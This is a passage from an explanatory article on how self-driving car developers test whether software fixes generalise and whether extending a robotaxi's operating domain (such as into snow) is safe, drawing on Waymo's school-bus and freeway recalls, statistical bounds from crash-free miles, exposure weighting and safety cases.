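Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so one badly marked closure can produce several incidents in a day. If all seven entries in May came from one site, a developer who trained on four of the recordings and tested on the other three would be testing on near-copies of the training data.

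### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began, at least in part, as a regression. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a stopped school bus, the system sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

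Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. The courtesy features had not changed, and the new prediction method may have been better on average. A test of either part alone could easily have missed the problem, as could a test of the whole car that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

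This repair addressed an identified cause, so it should generalise better than training on a few more recordings of buses. In December, Waymo said that the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined.

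The cars continued to pass stopped buses. By early January 2026, Austin's school district knew of 20 cases that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), though that total includes cases from before the fix. More followed, even after Waymo collected data on school buses in Austin for a day. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

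Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the fix may still have lowered the rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and more than six months of the school year remained afterwards. If the rate had not changed, about three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only slightly more than half did, the monthly rate fell to about a third of its earlier level, even before allowing for any growth of the fleet. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot make this comparison properly. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

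At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hit.

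The NTSB account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. But retraining the car to stop for school buses would not have helped, because it had already stopped. With better recognition, the car might not have needed to ask Waymo's staff. Waymo could also train its staff differently, or require a second opinion before a car passes something that may be a school bus.

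### Why the incidents do not prove overfitting

Waymo's filings describe changes to software and operations, but not whether the company trained on mined recordings of the failures. The incidents show that the fixes failed to cover later cases, but overfitting is only one possible reason. The cars may also have met more closures in the autumn, or kinds of closure that no earlier recording contained. The latter would be unsurprising if the tail of rare situations is as heavy as Koopman fears.

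Several of these failures also had little to do with recognising objects. According to NHTSA, the cars in the flood recall could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In the school-bus recall, the software prioritised courtesy over staying stopped, and on the freeway it sometimes prioritised other hazards over a construction zone. In each case, the software could have had the right information and weighed it wrongly. Mining more images of water, buses and cones would do little to correct that weighting.

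Waymo regards the recalls as evidence that its process works. A spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway events. It also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. Waymo has an obvious interest in that figure, but even if it is accurate, a car can be much safer than a human on average and still be unusually bad at construction zones, where workers are at risk.

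The record does include some collisions. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over a crash at an intersection. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions, then crashed when something briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

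### Experiments with narrow fixes

Researchers can test whether a fix generalises because they know what the model trained on. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) did this with distorted photographs in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Networks trained on one type of distortion became better than people at recognising objects under that distortion, but still did very poorly under others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) did not make a network robust to uniform noise (every pixel made randomly lighter or darker), although both look grainy to a person.

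A camera model trained on one kind of simulated snow may learn to handle that snow's texture but still fail in real snow, or even in snow from another simulator.

How far a fix generalises depends on how varied the training examples are. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that carefully tuned training with random noise also helped against many distortions that were not in the training data. So a fix can work beyond the training examples, but nobody can tell from those examples alone how far.

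*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the data loop. It describes AdaVision, a tool with which people search a huge image collection for groups of pictures that a model gets wrong. Fine-tuning on the examples they found also fixed the errors on unseen pictures from the same groups, without lowering ordinary accuracy, and improved results on some other datasets. This is good evidence that training on found failures can work. But people had first described what the failures had in common and collected many examples of each group, whereas a single recording of a man behind a board provides only one example and no description of the group it belongs to.

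In NVIDIA's trial with night images, training on the images chosen by the ensemble improved bicycle detection only about half as much on test images chosen by experts as on the combined test set. The fix carried over to images found in another way, but less fully than the combined result suggested.

### Withheld sibling scenarios

A developer can apply the same idea to each failure it fixes by using sibling scenarios, which share the failure's suspected cause but differ in other ways. It trains the system on some of them and withholds the rest from the engineers working on the fix.

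For closed freeway lanes, the family might include:

- a ramp closed by a sign, with no cones
- a lane closed by cones with wide gaps between them
- cones that the wind has knocked over
- a lane that workers close while the car is already in it
- a police car that slowly weaves across all lanes to hold back traffic

The developer should withhold whole types of closure from training and test on them. If it splits recordings at random, every type will probably appear in both training and test data, and the test will only measure whether the model handles types it has already seen. A developer that had trained on closed ramps in April and tested on rows of cones might have found the weakness before 18 May. But in April, someone would have had to realise that a ramp sign and a row of cones belong to the same family, which is easier to see in hindsight.

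The engineer who diagnosed the failure is likely to think of variations that fit the diagnosis, so it helps if someone else chooses the withheld variations, or if they come from another city.

The result can be expressed as a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the failure rates before and after retraining:

| Test | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings used in training | 100% | 5% | 95 points |
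| Withheld siblings | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

The 70-point difference is the part of the improvement that did not carry over. The new model is still better than the old one, and releasing it might be reasonable. But the developer should not consider the problem solved and should keep any ODD restriction in place.

Showing that a fix generalises requires testing the model on a fair number of siblings. If it handles 20 out of 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across the family is still about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, it would have to handle 59 out of 59, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. These figures assume that the siblings are a random sample of the family, which is rarely true when people invent them.

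Software can produce some of the variety. In *Scenic* (2019), which introduced the scenario language of that name, Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues started from one image of a car that a detector had misread. They varied its features one at a time to find which caused the error, then generated new training images that shared only those features. Training on images of other cars close to the camera made the detector more precise, but training on cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original did not help.

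The new images helped because the group first looked for the cause. By finding the cause, a developer can also learn when not to retrain. If a courtesy rule sends the car past a school bus, training on more buses may make the error less common but leave the rule to cause it in situations the new data doesn't cover. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, the driving model needs no new data. In the first freeway recall report, the cause field is empty, but Waymo gives two possible causes elsewhere, joined by "and/or". An outsider can't tell how many of the seven cars failed for each reason, or whether Waymo knew.

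### Negative flips

When a developer replaces a model, the new version usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right, even if it makes fewer errors overall. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips. If *f*<sub>+</sub> is the share of cases that go from wrong to right and *f*<sub>−</sub> the share that go from right to wrong, the error rates are related by

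$$e_{\text{new}}=e_{\text{old}}-f_{+}+f_{-}$$

Suppose the old version fails 500 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one fails 400. The new version may have fixed 100 scenarios and broken none, or fixed 250 and broken 150, and the score would be the same. In the second case, riders and regulators will see failures in 150 scenarios that the old version handled.

Many flips happen by chance, because retraining alone can change a model's answers in borderline cases. This also makes fixes look better than they are. If a developer has collected 100 failures, and 40 of them are borderline cases that any newly trained version has a 50% chance of getting wrong, retraining without any new data would "fix" about 20 of the 100. Other borderline cases, which the old version happened to get right, would go wrong. Comparing the new version with a baseline retrained without the added recordings would help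 show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right. With ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> as the ordinary loss on example *i* and *D<sub>i</sub>* as the difference between the two models' outputs, the loss has the form

$$L=\sum_i \ell_i+\sum_i(\alpha+\beta c_i)\,D_i$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it did not. If α is 1 and β is 5, agreeing with the old model counts six times as much where the old model was right. The new model therefore has less reason to copy old mistakes, such as missing a man behind plywood.

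Ensembles reduced flips further, because the average of several networks depends less on how any one of them happened to train. But a car has limited computing power, so running several large networks instead of one may be too slow.

These experiments used image classifiers and counted every picture equally. In driving, one wrong response to a school bus is worse than a hundred slightly awkward lane changes. The school-bus regression also arose from a combination of two parts, so comparing only the old and new predictors' outputs might have shown many small differences and no obvious danger.

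### Regression gates

A regression gate is a set of tests that every new version must pass before release. It typically includes cases that earlier versions got wrong and later ones fixed. Its power depends on how many tests there are of each kind. Suppose an update spoils one in 500 encounters with stopped school buses. If the gate contains 100 such encounters, the chance that the new version passes all of them is

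$$0.998^{100}\approx 0.82$$

so the gate would probably miss the problem. With 1,500 varied encounters, the chance falls to 5%. Replaying recordings at random is an inefficient way to get there. A developer who suspects that the new predictor affects courtesy features can concentrate on long waits behind and opposite buses, where such a fault would be most likely to appear.

A very strict gate creates a different problem, because it can reject good versions by chance. Suppose a version must pass 1,000 critical cases, and even a good version has a 0.1% chance of failing each one, perhaps because the simulation doesn't run identically every time. A good version would then pass the gate only 37% of the time. Engineers will be tempted to rerun the tests or make small changes until everything passes. Both weaken the gate, because they let some versions pass by luck. A fairer rule is to run each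 failed case many times and compare its failure rate with the old version's.

The gate also grows after every incident, which improves its ability to catch old mistakes more than its ability to find new ones. Waymo could have added all seven May entries to its gate, and a software version that passed them might still have entered the closures in November.

### When developers tune to the test

A test loses its value when developers use its results to make choices, even if they never train on it. Suppose a team has 20 candidate versions that are all equally good and would handle 90% of situations on the road. Their scores on a finite test suite will differ by chance. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will score almost 92% on average on a suite of 1,000 scenarios, and about 97% on a suite of 50. If the team picks that candidate and reports its score, it will overstate the candidate's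 true success rate.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created data in which the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. When an analyst repeatedly used the held-out data to choose which inputs to include, the classifier overfitted to that data and scored well above 50% on it.

They also proposed a remedy, called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from each test:

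1. Calculate the score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, report only the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, report the held-out score with some random noise added.

Each answer reveals little about the held-out examples, so the analyst can ask many more questions before the test loses its value. A driving developer would find it hard to limit all its test feedback this way, because engineers want to know exactly which scenario failed and why. But it could keep one suite for diagnosis and give engineers only an approximate total from another.

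Researchers who looked for this kind of overfitting found little of it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections to which researchers had been tuning their models for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

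Recht and colleagues concluded that the fall probably came from slightly harder images in the new tests, rather than from overfitting to the old ones. If tuning to the old tests had caused it, models that gained a few points on the old test should have gained less on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with more than one point on the new test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions with a public test set and a separate final one, and also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

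One reason may be that different models make many of the same mistakes. In the example with 20 candidates and 1,000 scenarios, if the candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the winner scores only about 90.6% on average, because the scores differ much less by chance.

These results are reassuring for large tests that researchers use mainly for their total score. But a driving suite for a single kind of failure may contain only 50 scenarios, and engineers examine each failure and change the software until it disappears, which is much closer to training on the test. Driving companies have published no comparison like Recht and colleagues', so it is unknown whether this causes serious overfitting in practice.

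The fall in accuracy matters for driving even though overfitting did not cause it. An old test can still rank two versions correctly while overstating how well either will do on slightly different streets. Developers can therefore rely on the test more for ranking versions than for predicting the success rate after an ODD extension.

Fresh data is the most direct protection against this overfitting. A developer can seal a random sample of each month's driving and open one sample per release candidate. Once engineers have looked at individual failures in a sample, they move it into the training data or the regression gate and use a new sample for the next decision. For ordinary driving, the main expense is labelling. For closed freeway lanes, a fleet of more than 4,000 cars produced only eight known failures in five weeks, so a random monthly sample would probably contain none. The developer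 has to stage new closures on a test track or in simulation, and its engineers again face the difficulty of choosing variants they have not already thought of.

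## Testing whether the widened domain is safe enough

A retrained car might handle 95% of a fresh set of difficult scenarios, but nobody can calculate its crash rate from that figure, because the developer chose the scenarios for their difficulty rather than their frequency. To decide whether to add light snow to the ODD, the developer needs an estimate of crashes per mile driven in light snow, including crashes in situations it has never tested.

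### Weighting by exposure

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by how common it is in Germany.

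In driving, the weight is exposure. If scenarios of class *k* occur *e<sub>k</sub>* times per million miles, and the car fails in a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of them, its failure rate per million miles is

$$F=\sum_k e_k f_k$$

Here is an invented test suite for light snow. A failure is any unsafe response, such as sliding over a stop line, and most failures cause no injuries.

| Scenario class | Tests | Failures in tests | Encounters per million miles | Failures per million miles |
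|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a junction | 2,000 | 2 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Pedestrian walking in the road | 3,000 | 60 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Pedestrian falling in front of the car | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

The car passes 89.4% of the tests. On the road it would handle 99.86% of encounters of the kind tested, but they are so frequent that it would still fail about once every 1,400 miles.

If retraining halves the failures with falling pedestrians, the pass rate rises to 94.4%, but failures per million miles drop only from 702 to 701. If the same update also causes two more failures at junctions, the pass rate hardly changes, but failures per million miles rise to about 1,200.

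The severity of failures matters as well as their number. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that in ISO 21448 the size of an area, such as the known hazardous scenarios, represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose that a serious injury results from one in 100,000 failures at junctions, one in 2,000 failures involving pedestrians walking in the road, and one in ten involving falling pedestrians. The three classes then cause 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 serious injuries per million miles. Falls account for 0.3% of the failures on the road but two thirds of the serious injuries, so the developer was right to mine for them but would be wrong to use the pass rate as a measure of safety.

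The weighted estimate can also be very uncertain. With two failures in 2,000 junction tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800 failures per million miles. Narrowing it takes many more ordinary junctions, which are exactly what mining discards. The developer also has to measure exposure on a random sample of snowy driving, and any class missing from its list contributes nothing to the sum. (Importance sampling applies the same kind of weight to individual simulated runs.)

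### Miles without a crash

Ordinary road driving needs no such list, because each situation turns up about as often as it will in service. If crashes of a certain kind happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate after a clean record:

$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

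*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) popularized this kind of calculation. American traffic causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years. If one death occurred, the upper bound on the death rate would rise to 4.74/*n*, where *n* is the number of miles driven, and the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that deploying the cars sooner might save more lives overall, since cars already on the road might improve faster.

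Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so about a million miles may be enough to compare the crash rates of automated and human driving. A colleague made this point on a mailing list, and Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the automated miles must come from "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving. This requirement is hard to meet after an ODD extension.

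Suppose the robotaxi has driven 50,000 miles in snow without a serious crash. The bound is 3/50,000, or 60 serious crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 0.21 per million miles, so the bound is nearly 300 times the human rate. The snowy miles do rule out some faults. For example, a fault that caused a crash every 10,000 miles on average would have caused at least one by now with a probability of 99.3%.

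Fifty thousand miles is also a legal minimum. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 testing rules, requires a maker of ordinary cars to complete that distance with a test driver on board before applying for driverless testing. The maker needs 25,000 miles to change an existing driverless permit, for instance by adding a type of road or removing a restricted condition. The miles must cover the whole ODD, but the mileage rule sets no minimum for each condition, so very few might involve snow. The test driver may also have prevented crashes that would have counted against the system.

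Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total test mileage required before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones. Even after a million miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as three per million miles. Testing to these minimums can reveal a bad system, but it can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

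### How much old miles count

The developer may have 100 million miles of driving from before the extension, and these seem worth using because many of the car's skills carry over. It still has to recognise red lights and yield to cyclists, and snow in the air may not affect either very much. But those miles contain no evidence about braking on packed snow, and retraining may also have changed how the car behaves on dry streets.

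*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. For machine-learned components, it says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because engineers cannot explain the models well enough. If developers followed this rule literally, they would have to start counting miles again after every update.

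*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving the old miles partial weight. A simplified version of the idea adds a share *w* of the old miles to the 50,000 new ones:

| Weight of an old mile | Equivalent miles in snow | Upper bound, serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 1.05 million | 2.9 |
| 100% | 100.05 million | 0.03 |

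The result depends almost entirely on *w*, which engineers cannot get from the crash record. They have to justify its value from what they know about the two domains, preferably separately for each type of failure. For example, miles driven in the old domain might count for a lot in judging whether the car runs red lights, but for nothing in judging whether it slides on ice.

The paper itself uses conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a full probability distribution over possible crash rates, which nobody really knows. The conservative version asks only for a few statements that engineers can defend, then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them. In a simple case, an engineer has a confidence of θ that the crash rate is at most *a*, and wants to show that it is at most *b*. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is either exactly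 *a* or just above *b*. After *n* miles without a crash, the confidence that the target has been met is

$$\frac{\theta e^{-an}}{\theta e^{-an}+(1-\theta)e^{-bn}}$$

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, this gives:

| Confidence before driving in snow | After 50,000 miles | After 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 98.2% |

An engineer who starts at 90% confidence needs about 4.2 million clean miles to reach 95%, while the 3/*n* rule would require 15 million. Earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of driving, but after only 50,000 miles, practically all the confidence still comes from that evidence, which could be simulation, track tests or old miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends the method for combining road tests with such evidence.

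According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), earlier studies also showed how safe driving before a software change can support a claim about driving after it. Some of those arguments assume that the change was an improvement. Developers can be wrong about this. After Waymo's August 2025 software release, its cars drove past stopped school buses.

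The conservative method also assumes that test results are independent. A hundred snowy trips down the same street provide less evidence than a hundred in different places. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to dependent results. They find that unless an engineer has a certain level of confidence before testing starts, even favourable results will eventually lower the engineer's confidence that the system is reliable enough.

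### Estimating what nobody has seen

The developer can also use its logs to estimate how often the car will meet something new. Suppose it has logged 10,000 unusual events in snow and sorted them into kinds, and that 400 events are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{400}{10{,}000}=4\%$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, take any one event out of the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For 400 of the 10,000 events it doesn't, so 4% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

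The Good–Turing method can also help detect a heavy tail. In the earlier example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of failure, a million miles produced about 100 failures, almost all of different kinds. From these, the method would correctly predict that nearly every future failure will be of a new kind. If there were only ten kinds, each would already have occurred about ten times, and the predicted share of new kinds would be close to zero.

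The car may handle a new kind of event well. But if 4% of the events it encounters are new, and it responds correctly to 60% of those and 99.9% of familiar ones, the new events will cause 94% of its errors.

The estimate assumes that the logged events are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Mining breaks both assumptions, and the error can go either way:

- If the developer keeps every event of a rare kind but only a tenth of the common ones, the share of one-off events rises. With 9,000 common events cut to 900, the estimate would be 400/1,900, or 21%.
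- If one event enters the log as 40 video frames, its kind no longer looks like a one-off, and the estimate is too low.
- A search for pedestrians who slip will return many pedestrians who slip, and can create the impression that little else happens in snow.
- If no trigger fires for a certain kind of event, that kind never enters the log at all.

The developer should use a random sample of snowy driving, count each encounter once, and start again when it moves to a city with different streets.

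The result also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds. If "pedestrian in the road" is a single kind, it has occurred thousands of times. If they also record clothing, posture and distance, almost every event becomes unique. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors worn on the body. Describing each moment by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so more of the data fell into states with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples.

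That figure isn't an estimate for driving. In their experiments, Pal and colleagues also used each state's observed frequency as its probability, which gives states that never occurred a probability of zero. Their public test data consisted of five-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, so neighbouring windows were not independent. But in driving too, a developer could make its Good–Turing estimate look better by merging categories, so it should fix them before counting.

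### Coverage with probabilities

Measures of ODD coverage usually count how many combinations of conditions the tests include, giving the same weight to a combination that occurs every day and one that occurs once in ten years. Wiesbrock's proposal, published in September 2026, adds probabilities to the description of the ODD so that the developer can draw test cases in proportion to how often their conditions are expected to occur.

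It is hard to estimate how often conditions coincide because they depend on one another. Suppose snow falls in 3% of hours and the temperature is below freezing in 20%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.6% of hours, but the real share may be close to 3%. A full table of these dependencies for a whole ODD would be far too large to maintain. Wiesbrock therefore has engineers specify how common each condition is by itself and describe the important dependencies with simple functions. Software then computes a complete Bayesian network from these inputs.

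Such a model also indicates when to stop testing. If the failure rate is about *p*, and the developer wants to measure it to within ±*d* with 95% confidence, the number of randomly drawn test cases must be at least

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 p$$

Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value requires about 15,400 cases, and a rate of one in a million requires about 15 million. Nobody could label that many recordings by hand, and Wiesbrock suggests combining the method with simulation.

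A developer can also reweight tests it has already run, as in the cat-and-dog example, but only if every relevant class contains some of those tests. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically. For example, a class called "pedestrian in snow" might include both people in dark coats, whom the car detects, and people in white coats, whom it misses.

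An average over the whole ODD can hide a serious problem in part of it. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that very rarely fails to detect light-skinned people on the track and fails to detect dark-skinned people 200 times as often, yet meets its overall target. Similarly, if snow accounts for 1% of a robotaxi's miles and the car fails 20 times as often in snow as elsewhere, its overall failure rate rises by only 19%. The developer therefore needs a separate target for snow.

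Wiesbrock's detailed model describes automatic trains, which follow a fixed track. City streets have more kinds of actors and more dependencies, and the paper does not show that engineers could correctly estimate all the probabilities such a model would need for a robotaxi.

ISO 34505, an international standard published in June 2025, describes how to select and rank scenarios and turn them into test cases (ISO, 2025). A scenario might be a pedestrian falling in front of the car on a snowy street. A test case adds the inputs, the steps, the test platform and the expected result, such as the car stopping at least one metre from the pedestrian.

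ISO 34505 also covers the steps after a test, when engineers compare the test they specified with the one that took place and assess whether the simulation was valid. They then evaluate how often the tested situations occur in reality and how much the tests cover. The standard sets requirements for evaluating real exposure but only gives recommendations for evaluating coverage. Criticality and complexity are further criteria for evaluating test cases (ISO, 2025). A developer that follows the standard can therefore keep its difficult mined cases, as long as it also considers how common they are.

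### The safety case

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. California's rules define it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence", that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires such an argument and lists many topics it should cover, but largely leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the developer.

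*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria, which apply to all driving together, from criteria for individual scenarios. A global criterion for snow might be fewer than 0.2 serious crashes per million snowy miles. A scenario criterion might be that the car responds safely to 98% of pedestrians walking in the road. A car could meet the global criterion and still be dangerous in one rare scenario. It could also meet every scenario criterion and crash in a scenario that nobody listed.

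For the snow extension, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car handles known hazards | Withheld scenarios, weighted by exposure and severity | Exposure figures from the wrong city |
| Unknown hazards cause little harm | Random snowy miles, a Good–Turing estimate | Too few miles, a heavy tail |
| The car stops safely if the snow gets too heavy | Track tests of the safe stop | Snow that the car does not detect |
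| The developer will notice new problems | Monitoring of the fleet | Errors that raise no flag |

Waymo has published its general approach. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out a framework that covers, among other things, how severe a conflict could be and what role the Waymo car plays in it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the decision to release as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has dealt with all known failures.

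Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a deployment is safe enough. They cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will drive, known risks, and monitoring for new ones, according to the statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). The company argues that no single metric can establish safety. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

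The companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* assessed safety using criteria that included collision avoidance, scenario coverage, certification tests and mileage targets. They relied partly on engineers' judgement to combine these criteria. One participant emphasised how hard it is to know when a system has done enough road testing.

Critics doubt that such an argument can deal with unknown hazards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of triggering conditions has a heavy tail, finding enough of them may be economically infeasible. Then, even if all the evidence about known hazards supported a release, it might not justify high confidence that the system is safe. The paper therefore considers monitoring after release essential, although monitoring will find some hazards only when they endanger people.

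A safety case also depends on the developer's own evidence and judgement. Outsiders can read Waymo's criteria but can't check most of the evidence for a particular release. The release that led to the school-bus recall had presumably gone through Waymo's approval process.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

After release, crash statistics can test whether the safety case was right. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its method comes from peer-reviewed work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which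 covered 56.7 million miles.

An independent study by IIHS, the insurance industry's road-safety institute, supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

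Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not meet their test. Their figure assumes a record without deaths, and Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately. The total also combines many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the data by release would make the statistics less precise, but the combined data cannot show whether the latest release is better or worse than average.

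The data does separate cities, which gives some information about geographic extensions. In three of the five cities, Waymo had no crash with a serious injury:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper 95% bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page shows a reduction of 100% for all three, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles than for Atlanta. A fleet with the human rate of serious crashes would have about a 15% chance of driving as far as Waymo did in Atlanta without one. Waymo's other results there, such as 87% fewer crashes with any injury, are better evidence because they rest on more events.

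Neither comparison gives separate results for newly added weather. The five cities in Waymo's figures do not yet include Denver, and Waymo notes that they get no appreciable snow, so the figures provide no direct evidence about winter driving. Even if the total had included 50,000 snowy miles with a crash rate 100 times the average, the overall rate would have risen by only about 2%. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers is an annual average.

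Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes will probably matter more in snow, which lengthens braking distances for all vehicles.

Injury rates also don't capture failures that hurt nobody. When an empty car enters deep water, or seven cars drive into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone, the number of injury crashes doesn't change. The comparison excludes freeways anyway, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them, but Waymo plans to report them separately.

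Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance they drive. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Outsiders would need both crash counts and mileage for each new condition to find out whether an ODD extension was safe.
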